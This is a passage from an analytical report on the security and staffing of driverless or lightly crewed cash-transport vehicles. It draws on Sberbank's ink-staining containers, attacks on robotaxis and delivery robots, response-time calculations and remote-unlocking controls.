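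In October 2017 the bank had 4,177 containers and sent out 5,185 crews a day, so at least 1,000 crews worked without one. If managers gave containers to the safer routes first, those routes would have had fewer robberies even without them.

Novikov also cited Sweden, where he said robbers attacked crews about 70 times a year until 2001 but only three times in 2007, after a 2006 rule made containers compulsory. But the English label on his chart is "ATM attacks in Sweden", so the numbers may describe explosions at cash machines. The numbers also fell from 70 in 2000 to 13 in 2005, before the rule took effect, so the chart can't show that the law caused the fall. Swedish companies may have adopted containers voluntarily in those years.

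The case for containers depends only partly on these figures. A robber who knows that the notes will be worthless has little reason to attack, and a smaller crew exposes fewer people if an attack happens anyway. Sberbank relied on crews of three until 2009, and an average of almost one person still died in each of its 14 robberies.

### What ink cannot protect

Ink does not damage gold or jewellery. Sberbank carries precious metals, jewellery and envelopes with card PINs outside the containers, and allows no more than 2 kg of coins in each container. A crew that collects a shop's notes in a container may therefore have to carry the shop's coins separately. Robbers may not want coins, which are heavy for their value, but a jeweller's delivery still needs guards or another kind of lock.

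The containers can also go off by mistake. Novikov said false activations had at times reached 10 per cent, but did not specify whether this was a share of trips, containers or something else. He blamed manufacturing defects, staff errors and very heavy use. The Bank of Russia examines stained roubles and exchanges them at full value, so a false activation causes a delay but the money isn't lost. Sberbank can't send the containers by air because of their explosive mechanism, and their use was restricted around events such as the football World Cup.

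### The risk to a lone collector

A lone collector has nobody to keep watch while they carry a container, to drive them away from an attack or to call an ambulance if they collapse. Sberbank uses body-worn cameras when one person services a payment terminal or a cash machine. For some machines, the collector can load and remove notes through a transit cassette without opening the safe. These measures replace much of the control that a second custodian provides against theft, but not the physical help that a second person could give during an assault. Neither of Novikov's presentations gives injury figures for people who work alone.

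Hostage-taking is harder to judge, and Novikov doesn't discuss it. A container that the crew can't open gives a robber less reason to threaten them, but only if the robber believes they can't open it. A robber who doesn't believe this may hurt the collector to try to make them open it. A better-informed gang could take the collector to the place where the container is programmed to open and wait for the programmed time.

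Sberbank has been developing a container that staff can set off remotely, with sensors that report its position if someone steals it. A control room operator could spoil the notes without the hostage's help. But a robber who knows this might threaten to kill the hostage unless the operator leaves the container alone. The bank would need a clear rule that the hostage's life comes first, and the operator would need to know it in advance.

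The pressure to use small crews is likely to continue. Large Russian companies told the central bank that even high wages do not guarantee enough recruits, and they expect the shortage to get worse. Automated driving would not help much with a crew of one, because the same person drives and carries the money to the door. If the van drove itself, the collector could rest or keep watch between stops, but the company would still have to pay them.

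The crew of a cash vehicle may also do little guarding. Sberbank's one-person van, the SmartCar, has no armour and holds 18 containers in electronically locked compartments. Whenever the collector takes one into a shop, the other 17 stay in the unattended van on the street.

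## Robbery and theft when nobody is aboard

Sberbank's lone collector stays close to the van, but a driverless cash van with no crew would be unattended for the whole round. It would also be easier to stop than an ordinary cash van, because an automated driving system brakes for anyone who stands in front of it.

### Holding a vehicle in place

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, has spent months blocking delivery robots in Philadelphia to protest about jobs, privacy and pedestrian safety. She says she usually delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes (Hindustan Times, *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*). On 14 October 2026, the date given in Sottile's *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026), she stood in front of an Uber Eats robot until a crowd gathered and the police came, arrested her and cited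 her for disorderly conduct. Pennsylvania classes such robots as pedestrians, and drivers must yield to them at crossings, but the robots must give way to people on foot, so this one could not lawfully have pushed past her.

Attackers have used the same behaviour to trap people in robotaxis. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and threatened to kill the three passengers. They called Waymo, whose staff stayed on the phone but would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, and the car drove off when he moved back. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the police arrived shortly afterwards and that their report supports the passengers' account.

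A more violent attack followed at about 3.30 am on 9 May. A man grabbed the front bumper of a Waymo at a traffic light, and the car stayed where it was. He and a second man then smashed the windscreen in front of the passenger, Sherman Watson. A remote assistant noticed that the car wasn't moving and called the police. But Waymo's staff could not tell Watson when officers would arrive and refused to move the car because it was blocked, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Watson was stuck for about ten minutes. The glass may also have cut him, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*.

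Watson had good reason to want the car to push its way out. But an operator looking through a car's cameras may not see someone beside a wheel, and a wrong guess could kill that person. Cruise's software made much the same mistake. The case for pushing past people is much weaker when a van carries only money, since nobody aboard needs rescuing. A driverless cash van should therefore yield even to robbers, and its owner has to protect the money another way.

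Robbers also have nobody to threaten in an empty vehicle. When five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and banged on the windows, he felt safe inside. He told Griffith that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The men gave up after about five minutes. As far as the account shows, they had no tools, but a gang after cash would bring some.

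### A driver who kept moving

A trained driver can make a vehicle much harder to stop. On 22 April 2021, robbers attacked an armoured Toyota Land Cruiser carrying cash on a South African highway. Dashcam video shows the driver, Leo Prinsloo, noticing something in his mirror and watching it for about 30 seconds. Then a white pickup sped past and bullets hit the windows. Prinsloo drove evasively, apparently striking at least two vehicles, while the attackers closed in and fired again. About two and a half minutes after the first shots, the Land Cruiser got stuck. Prinsloo took a rifle from his partner and got out, but the attackers had fled, according to Security Management's *Driver of Armored Vehicle Expertly Avoids Assailants* (2021). They were still at large when the article appeared.

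An automated driving system might have kept going through the gunfire, because gunfire doesn't obstruct the lane. But it would probably have braked as soon as a vehicle cut in front of it, and its designers would not have let it strike other cars. Prinsloo also had experience that few drivers share, having served in a police special operations unit and taught a course for lone operators. The bulletproof glass mattered too, though an automated van could also have it.

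The video shows one success, and it became famous partly because it was unusual. The robbery in Roodepoort succeeded even though the driver had an armed escort.

A company could try to program a van to flee from robbers. The software would have to distinguish robbers from police officers, protesters and drunk people, sometimes at motorway speed. If it made a mistake, the van could kill a bystander while protecting a load that was insured.

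The strongest reason to take people out of cash vehicles is that robbers hurt them. In the United States, 49 per cent of attempted robberies of armoured vehicles involved violence, compared with 3 per cent of bank robberies, according to FBI data compiled by the risk consultancy Lowers & Associates and quoted in Security Management.

### What happens to sidewalk robots

Most attacks on sidewalk robots are vandalism. During 2026, people in American cities kicked, tipped over and beat them. A man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). In Los Angeles, Jag Gonzalez found a robot lying face down and set it back on its wheels. Three hours later, he saw a man kicking the same robot on another corner. These robots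 cannot right themselves, so when one is knocked over, a remote operator can do little except send someone or hope that a passer-by helps.

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Semafor that such problems arose in less than 1 per cent of 100,000 trips, or fewer than 1,000. This is the company's own count, and it seems to cover everything from graffiti to kicks, so the theft rate must be lower. Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless there is danger. Its rival Coco fits its robots with an alarm, which an operations manager said tends to deter tampering.

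The police may not pursue these cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the city's police were not investigating two recent incidents of robot abuse, though people who damage robots can face charges.

In Los Angeles in 2023, two people tried to load a Serve robot into a truck in daylight, one of the few documented attempts to steal a whole robot. The robot got away by itself, and its video of the attempt led to two convictions, according to The Star's *Food delivery robots are defending themselves with video footage* (2023). Serve gave the police footage both voluntarily and under subpoena, according to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*. The company had already met the police to agree on how they would communicate. Neither article mentions a remote operator stepping in.

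Cameras have also helped to identify people who damage robotaxis. KQED reported that in 2024 they led the police to a suspect in 17 Waymo tyre slashings, who pleaded not guilty. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged another man over damage to several Waymos in 2025. He allegedly stamped on the windscreen of one while a passenger was inside.

But cameras on a vehicle don't guarantee an arrest. In January 2026, a burglar stole clothes from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a Waymo. The car had 29 cameras and the ride was tied to a user account, but the account didn't lead police to the burglar. By the time police filed a warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the interior video, and the faces in the exterior video were blurred. Nearly six months after the burglary, police still hadn't arrested anyone, according to Jacobs in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*. Waymo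 also refused to give Watson its video of the attack on his car.

A cash company could avoid most of these failures by keeping unblurred video for months and agreeing in advance to share it with the police. That would help catch robbers but not stop them from leaving with the money.

Thefts from driverless delivery vans are harder to assess because no Chinese van company seems to publish a count, even though Shenzhen's monitoring platform treats lost goods as a risk event. Thefts may be rare, or companies may pay for missing parcels without disclosing the losses.

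### Why small losses are tolerable

Suppose a sidewalk robot carries $30 meals and thieves take one in every 100. The average loss is 30 cents a trip. An attendant who earned $20 an hour and accompanied two deliveries an hour would cost $10 a trip. Even if the attendant prevented every theft, the company would spend $10 to save 30 cents, so it is better off refunding customers whose meals are stolen.

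The sums are very different for cash. A guard who costs $20 an hour and covers four stops an hour costs $5 a stop. If the van carries $50,000, the guard is worth paying for when they prevent at least one total loss in every 10,000 stops. South African robbers attack at most roughly one collection in 42,000, but those collections have armed crews. Robbers would probably attack unguarded vans much more often, since they choose their targets and a van full of money with nobody aboard would be an obvious one.

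The theft record of sidewalk robots is a poor guide to the risk for cash vehicles, because a thief who breaks into a food robot gets only a meal and risks a conviction. The same lock and camera might fail within days if the robot carried banknotes.

### The response-time condition

A locked container protects its contents only if help arrives before someone opens it:

resistance time > detection time + verification time + arrival time

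Resistance time is how long the container withstands an attack. Detection time is how long an alarm takes to go off, and verification time is how long a person takes to confirm that the attack is real. Arrival time is how long guards or police take to reach the vehicle.

Suppose a cash container can resist an attack for six minutes. Sensors detect the attack after 15 seconds, and a remote guard takes another 45 seconds to verify it on camera. Armed guards arrive nine minutes later, and until then the remote guard can watch the robbers but has no way to stop them. By the time help arrives, the robbers have had four minutes with an open container.

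Better cameras or a faster operator would not close the gap, because the control room accounts for only one of the ten minutes.

| Change to the example | Container resists for | Help arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 minutes too late |
| Instant detection and verification | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes too late |
| Alarm waits 3.9 minutes for a free operator | 6 minutes | 13.9 minutes | 7.9 minutes too late |
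| Guards 4 minutes away | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute to spare |
| Stronger container | 11 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute to spare |

The mean wait is 3.9 minutes in the illustrative fleet of 60 vans with two operators, so robbery alarms should go ahead of vans stuck behind lorries. Skipping verification would save 45 seconds, but guards would then have to go out every time someone kicked a van. A lost connection should also count as an alarm, because the remote guard cannot check the van without one.

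Stationing guards closer would close the gap, but the company would need about five times as many guard posts to cover the same city. At an average of 30 km/h, guards can travel 4.5 km in nine minutes but only 2 km in four, and the area each post can protect shrinks with the square of that distance. The guards must also be free when the alarm goes off, and strong enough to deal with the gang they find.

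Early warning and evasive driving also give help more time to arrive. If Prinsloo's crew had called for help when he first looked in the mirror, and the robbers had reached the container only when his vehicle got stuck, the gap in the example above would have been 45 seconds instead of four minutes. A van that stops as soon as someone blocks it loses most of that time.

Putting less cash in each container reduces what robbers can take before guards arrive. Suppose the company divides $50,000 equally among ten containers that each take six minutes to open, and guards arrive after ten minutes. Robbers working on one container at a time would open the first after six minutes but would need 12 to open the second, so the loss is $5,000. A larger gang could attack several containers at once, and the van must hold them firmly enough that nobody can carry them off unopened.

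Even if nobody comes to stop the robbery, a neutralisation system that spoils the banknotes with ink cuts the expected haul here from $50,000 to $2,500, at the 95 per cent success rate assumed earlier. If the cash is also split evenly among ten containers, a robbery that reaches only one of them has an expected haul of $250. If robbers know about the ink, a cash van then starts to look more like a food robot as a target, though they could still damage it.

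Response times vary too much for a company to rely on an average. In San Francisco in February 2024, a crowd attacked an empty Waymo just before 9 pm. Fire crews reached it at 9.03 pm, when it was already reported to be on fire, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*. The response was quick, but an ordinary car can withstand a crowd for only a few minutes. Shenzhen allows a van company 15 minutes to reach a vehicle on its night routes. If detection and verification take another minute, a cash container there would have to resist attack for more than 16 minutes.

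Remote detection works better against suspects who have no reason to hurry than against robbers cutting into a cash van, who know their time is limited. In September 2026, Waymo alerted the San Francisco police to young passengers handling a loaded gun in one of its cars, and officers stopped and arrested them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun*.

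### Attacks on the control room

If the container is strong and the guards are close, it may be easier to attack the people and systems that can open the van. Experts told Fortune (2026) that attackers are more likely to target the systems around autonomous cars than to take over the steering. Without any hacking, the San Francisco prankster Riley Walz got 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time, and the congestion led the company to disable rides until the next morning.

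A cash van's bookings would be a more serious target. Someone who could add a stop or change an address might send the van to robbers without touching its lock. The company therefore has to protect route changes as carefully as the command that opens the door.

A dishonest operator might open a van, ignore an alarm or tell a gang which van carries the most money. Criminals could also threaten an honest operator or their family. The risk of such threats may grow if companies remove crews, because the remote operator would become one of the few people who can release the money. Someone with a stolen password could also release it without contacting the operator, because the van's software would treat their commands as genuine.

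Dual custody in vaults and pre-programmed neutralisation systems already provide some of the necessary controls, and the same ideas can govern remote unlocking.

**Two-person release** means that two authorised people must each approve an opening, preferably from different sites and with different equipment. Suppose a company has 20 operators, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being corrupt in a given year. There is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one of them is corrupt, which is enough for a gang if a single operator can open a van. The chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.02 per cent, although this optimistically assumes that the operators are independent, when a corrupt operator may recruit a colleague. Choosing the second person at random can make collusion harder.

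Threatening an operator is less useful if no operator can open the van alone. The company has to make this rule widely known, or criminals may threaten operators anyway. Operators also need a discreet way to signal that someone is forcing them to act.

A time lock prevents opening outside a set period or imposes a delay after the command. The delay gives colleagues time to notice an unexpected command and cancel it. A location limit keeps the container closed unless the van is at a scheduled stop, and software should check the position in more than one way. Both controls give little protection if the operator who requests an opening can also change the schedule, so someone else should control the schedule. Operators who help vans get past parked lorries also don't need permission to unlock the vans.

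These controls take staff time. If 60 cash vans each made 31 stops a day, staff would have to approve 1,860 openings a day. If two people each spent one minute on every approval, that would be 62 hours of work, or about nine operators' shifts. Nearly all the requests would be genuine, so the second person might soon approve them without looking. Occasional test requests that should be refused would show whether staff still check.

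A gang can satisfy all three controls by waiting at the right address at the right time and forcing the shopkeeper to accept the delivery. A remote guard who sees this on camera can refuse to open the container, but that may put the shopkeeper in more danger. A company that puts lives first would have to release the money, so it should keep the amount available at each stop small.

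## Ways to escort a driverless cash vehicle

A cash company could put its guards inside a self-driving van, in a car behind it or in a control room, or it could send the money without a guard. Few trials help it choose among these options. The best-known trial was a flight that ended at an ordinary cash van.

### Cash by drone

In June 2017, a Sberbank drone carried cash 10 km in a secure container from the bank's cash centre to a waiting van. It reached 180 km/h, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Bank Launches Drone Delivery Scheme*. CashEssentials' *Money from the sky?* (2017) suggested that regular deliveries could begin by the end of that year, but no public source seems to confirm that they did. The flight replaced only the drive from the cash centre to the van, so someone still had to take the money to a customer.

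The bank then planned to use a larger aircraft, the VRT300, an unmanned helicopter from the state-owned Russian Helicopters. The defence news publisher Shephard reported that it had a planned payload of 70 kg and a range of 150 km, and its article *Russia banking on drone cash transport* said Sberbank was to be the first customer, with a cash container under the fuselage. At a forum in St Petersburg, apparently in 2018, the manufacturer promised a pilot project with Sberbank by the end of the year, according to a press release in the aviation magazine Vertical.

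There seems to be no public record of that pilot or of any delivery to the bank. www1.ru (2023) reported that an Abu Dhabi fund, which had agreed in 2020 to support the VRT300 and a larger helicopter, later withdrew because of Western sanctions. The withdrawal probably hurt the project, but it doesn't show what happened to Sberbank's order. Novikov's later presentation lists drones as a way to carry the bank's containers, despite the limits on sending the containers by air.

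Sergei Vereikin, the head of Rosinkas, the Bank of Russia's cash carrier, doubts that drones will work. He told the news agency RIA Novosti that nothing is safer today than an armoured vehicle with cameras and an armed collector or crew. He also said that money is heavy and a drone might not even lift it. The news agency Prime reported this on 16 April 2026.

Cash containers would be too heavy for a small drone but not necessarily for one like the VRT300. Sberbank's largest planned container would hold 10,000 notes, which weigh about 10 kg. If the empty container weighed another 10 kg, the VRT300 could lift three, which would hold 150 million roubles in 5,000-rouble notes. Vereikin's doubts about efficiency are harder to answer. Sberbank's SmartCar holds 18 containers, so the aircraft would need six flights to match one van, and it would need a safe place to land near each customer.

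### Self-driving vans and cash

Sberbank has also developed self-driving cars, which its subsidiary SberAutoTech began testing in Moscow in December 2020 with drivers aboard, according to ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank began testing self-driving vehicles on the roads of Moscow* (2020). SberAutoTech and several other companies later proposed a three-year legal trial for driverless freight and passenger vehicles.

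Under the draft government resolution for that trial, a company would start in each new area with one remote operator per vehicle and an employee watching up to three vehicles by eye. After at least 100 hours without a crash caused by the software breaking traffic rules, the employee could withdraw. After another 100 hours without such a crash, one operator could monitor several vehicles.

The provision for police stops would be dangerous for a cash van. A police officer would ring the number painted on the vehicle's side and read out its registration, and the operator would have to stop it in the nearest safe place. A robber could make the same call, so a cash company would need a way to verify the caller, such as ringing back through the police control room. If the police asked for a company representative, the company would have an hour to send one, which is ten times as long as the example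 container in the previous section resists attack.

Searches of English-language news, the Russian web, and Chinese web pages and news found no road trial of a driverless cash vehicle. The closest Chinese example is a fleet of 15 driverless Neolix cars that patrol business parks and metro stations, described in the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First! Unmanned Patrol Vehicles Commence Road Testing in BDA* (2024). The searches did not cover Korean, Japanese or Arabic sources, or cash companies' annual reports, so they could have missed a trial.

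### What cash companies automate instead

Loomis, an international cash company, is fitting its fleet of more than 500 vehicles in Britain with cameras that face the road and the driver. Software warns drivers about risky behaviour as it happens and filters out unnecessary alerts, according to Business Motoring's *Loomis selects VisionTrack to support safety and risk reduction across UK fleet*. The announcement gives no results. The system may prevent some crashes, but it is designed for vehicles with a human driver.

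Sber (formerly Sberbank) uses AI to plan routes and forecast how much cash each site will need, according to the Russian news site 7info. It is also introducing software that scans video from its crews' cameras for outside threats. This could help a lone collector, but false alarms would far outnumber real attacks. Sber's crews make 825,000 trips a year, and robbers used to attack them less than once a year. If the software raised a false alarm on one trip in 100, it would produce 8,250 a year. That would be acceptable if an alarm only prompted the collector to check the mirror, but not if it called out the police.

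The bank now sends out just over 2,500 crews a day, about half as many as in October 2017. Better routes and falling demand may each explain some of the fall. Cash's share of Russian retail payments fell from 25.7 per cent in 2021 to 12.2 per cent in 2025, according to Bank of Russia's *Основные направления развития наличного денежного обращения на 2026* (2026). The central bank's plan to 2030 includes automated vault storage and a counter where carriers can hand over cash without its staff. None of the tasks it lists concerns driverless vehicles.

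Rosinkas also wants to make fewer trips, which would save the whole crew's time, whereas automating the drive saves only the driver's. Banks currently decide when it visits their cash machines, and Vereikin says it could save money by setting the timetable itself. Rosinkas is testing this in the Tambov region with machines that several banks share. Vereikin cites foreign estimates that shared networks save banks 25 to 30 per cent.

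### Who does what in four arrangements

A company that did automate the driving would still have to assign the crew's other tasks.

| Arrangement | Who makes the carry | Who holds custody | Who responds to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards aboard | A guard | The guards | The guards, with support from the control room |
| Guards in a following car | A guard from the car | The guards at stops, the company through a locked van between them | The guards, from outside the van |
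| Remote guard with banknote neutralisation | The customer's staff, or an employee who meets the van | The company, until the recipient signs | The remote guard, who raises the alarm and can set off the ink |
| Small unescorted loads | The recipient | The company, until the recipient opens the compartment | Nobody on the scene |

Keeping guards aboard would change the round least. They could sign for bags, service cash machines and watch each other, as crews do now. But if robbers blocked the road, the van would stop with people inside. Protecting them would be a good reason to force the van out, which would not apply if it were empty, so the guards would need a way to take control. If that meant a steering wheel and pedals, at least one guard would have to be a trained driver, ready to take over during an ambush after hours of not driving.

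Guards in a following car would be farther from the explosives if robbers blew up the van. They would also be only seconds away, so they would almost certainly reach the van before a container gave way. They might still fail to stop the robbery, because the gang may be stronger than the escort, as the robbery in Roodepoort showed. The van would also have to wait whenever a traffic light separated it from the car. Custody would be harder to track than with guards aboard, because nobody would be with the money. If a bag went missing between stops, the company would have to rely on the van's lock records.

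One car could escort several vans, but a convoy would be a more valuable target. The vans would also have to wait for one another at every stop, unless the guards let some go ahead unprotected.

### A guard in the control room

Sberbank has replaced some guards with remote monitoring. Novikov's *Современные технологии в работе подразделений инкассации Сбербанка* (2018) describes a system that lets a control-room operator watch a parked van while the crew is inside a customer's premises. The system can lock the engine, doors and safe remotely, and recognises staff by an electronic tag. Novikov said this allowed the bank to cut crews to two without reducing security, though he gave no incident figures.

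More than 560 vans also had a "drop safe", where a collector could deposit money that nobody could remove until the end of the route. Both systems allowed one person to serve the bank's customers, so the containers don't fully explain Sberbank's smaller crews. The bank had about 3,500 containers in July 2018, down from 4,177 the previous October, although two-person crews had become much more common.

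This is the best evidence for a remote guard, but it comes from vans whose crews were only a short walk away. With nobody aboard, the operator could lock the engine but could not stop robbers from towing the van, and the ink would then have to protect the money.

Someone would still have to carry the cash between the building and a driverless van. Novikov describes a service called "self-collection", in which a collector drives a van with a deposit machine to agreed places and waits there while customers come out and pay in their takings. If the van drove itself, nobody would need to be aboard. But a shop assistant without body armour would carry the takings across the pavement, at a time robbers could learn from the timetable.

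Self-collection also doesn't work for cash machines inside buildings, where someone has to open the safe and change the cassettes. Another Sberbank design, a van with a built-in cash machine for remote areas, avoids the need to carry cash from the vehicle into a building. A self-driving version could return to a vault for reloading, and residents would carry only what they withdrew.

### Loads too small to guard

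A grocery pilot in Leuven, Belgium, planned for mid-May to August 2026, shows how unescorted deliveries might work (Neerman, 2026, *Colruyt is rolling out a driverless delivery vehicle in Leuven*). The vehicle carried orders for two customers at a time and then returned to its base. Customers opened a compartment with a personal code. A remote driver steered the vehicle by video because the permit did not allow it to drive itself, although it reportedly could.

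A cash company could estimate the largest load worth sending this way:

break-even load = cost of an escort per stop ÷ chance of losing the load

If an escort costs $5 a stop, as in the earlier example, the break-even load is $5,000 when thieves take one load in 1,000 and $500 when they take one in 100. The formula assumes that an escort would prevent every loss and that bigger loads don't attract more thieves. The second assumption is doubtful, so the company should start using escorts for loads well below the break-even figure.

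Coins would be a sensible first load, since ten kilograms of 10-cent euro coins are worth only about €240. Rosinkas also carries ballot papers and school exam papers, which would be poor first loads because no refund could make up for losing them.

Small loads also mean many trips. A round of 31 stops would take 16 trips at two customers per trip. If each trip lasted an hour, two vehicles would be busy for eight hours. If each vehicle had its own remote driver, as in Leuven, the company would need two people to do the work of one van's crew.

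### The staffing sum

The labour that a company saves depends mainly on how many people it still sends out:

posts saved = present crew − people sent out − remote staff per van

Suppose a van has a crew of three and automation removes the driver. If one remote operator serves ten vans, each van uses a tenth of an operator's time, so the company saves 0.9 posts per van. At $20 an hour, that is worth $144 over an eight-hour round. The company would have to pay for the automated driving system, its maps and its recovery staff out of this sum.

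Where a collector works alone, automating the driving does not save a job, because someone still has to carry the cash. It also adds a tenth of the cost of an operator.

Remote guarding takes more time than answering a van's occasional requests for help. If a van makes 31 stops of five minutes each, the guard has to watch it for 155 minutes a day, about a third of an eight-hour shift. One guard could therefore cover at most three vans, and only if they never stopped at the same time.

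| Arrangement | Posts per round | Saved from a crew of three | Saved from a crew of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards aboard | 2.1 | 0.9 | None |
| One collector aboard | 1.1 | 1.9 | None |
| A driver and two guards in a following car | 3.1 | None | None |
| Remote guard, with customers making the carry | About 0.4 | About 2.6 | About 0.6 |
| Small loads in two remotely driven vehicles | 2 | 1 | None |

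The remote guard saves the most labour because customers do some of the work unpaid. The labour figure also leaves out any armed guards who wait nearby to respond to alarms.

Self-driving accounts for at most one of the 1.9 posts in the second row of the table, since Sberbank has shown that a lone collector can also drive the van. In 2018, only 5 per cent of the bank's crews still had three people, so saving 0.9 posts in each of those crews would have reduced its total crew posts by about 2 per cent. The saving allowed by law may be even smaller, because Indian and EU rules would still require several people aboard.

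### Shortages, fatigue and a better lookout

Companies that can't find enough staff may value automated driving even if it saves little money. With 300 people, a company can send out 100 crews of three. If each van needed only two guards and a tenth of an operator's time, the same 300 people could staff 142 vans. Einride and the supermarket chain Lidl cite driver shortages as one reason for the cabless goods truck they put into regular service between a German warehouse and a shop in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Einride and Lidl deploy first cabless autonomous truck in Germany* (2026).

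The argument may be weaker for cash transport, where driving may not be the hardest skill to find. Vereikin says Rosinkas wants physically strong recruits who have handled weapons and can learn to service cash machines. Their equipment alone weighs seven to ten kilograms. Automated driving would let the company consider people who can't drive, but they would still need to meet the other requirements.

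Fatigue is a better argument for lone collectors. Sber's crews drive about 124 million km a year, or roughly 150 km per trip. At an average of 40 km/h, that is nearly four hours of driving, on top of carrying bags and servicing machines. Driver-facing cameras like Loomis's can warn a tired driver, but a collector who could rest between stops might be more alert on the pavement.

A guard who isn't driving can also watch for people following the van. This adds little in a crew of three, where two people can already keep watch. It could help a lone collector much more, who otherwise has to watch the traffic and look for robbers at the same time. Automated driving may therefore improve safety most in vans with a lone collector, where it saves no wages because the collector is still needed.
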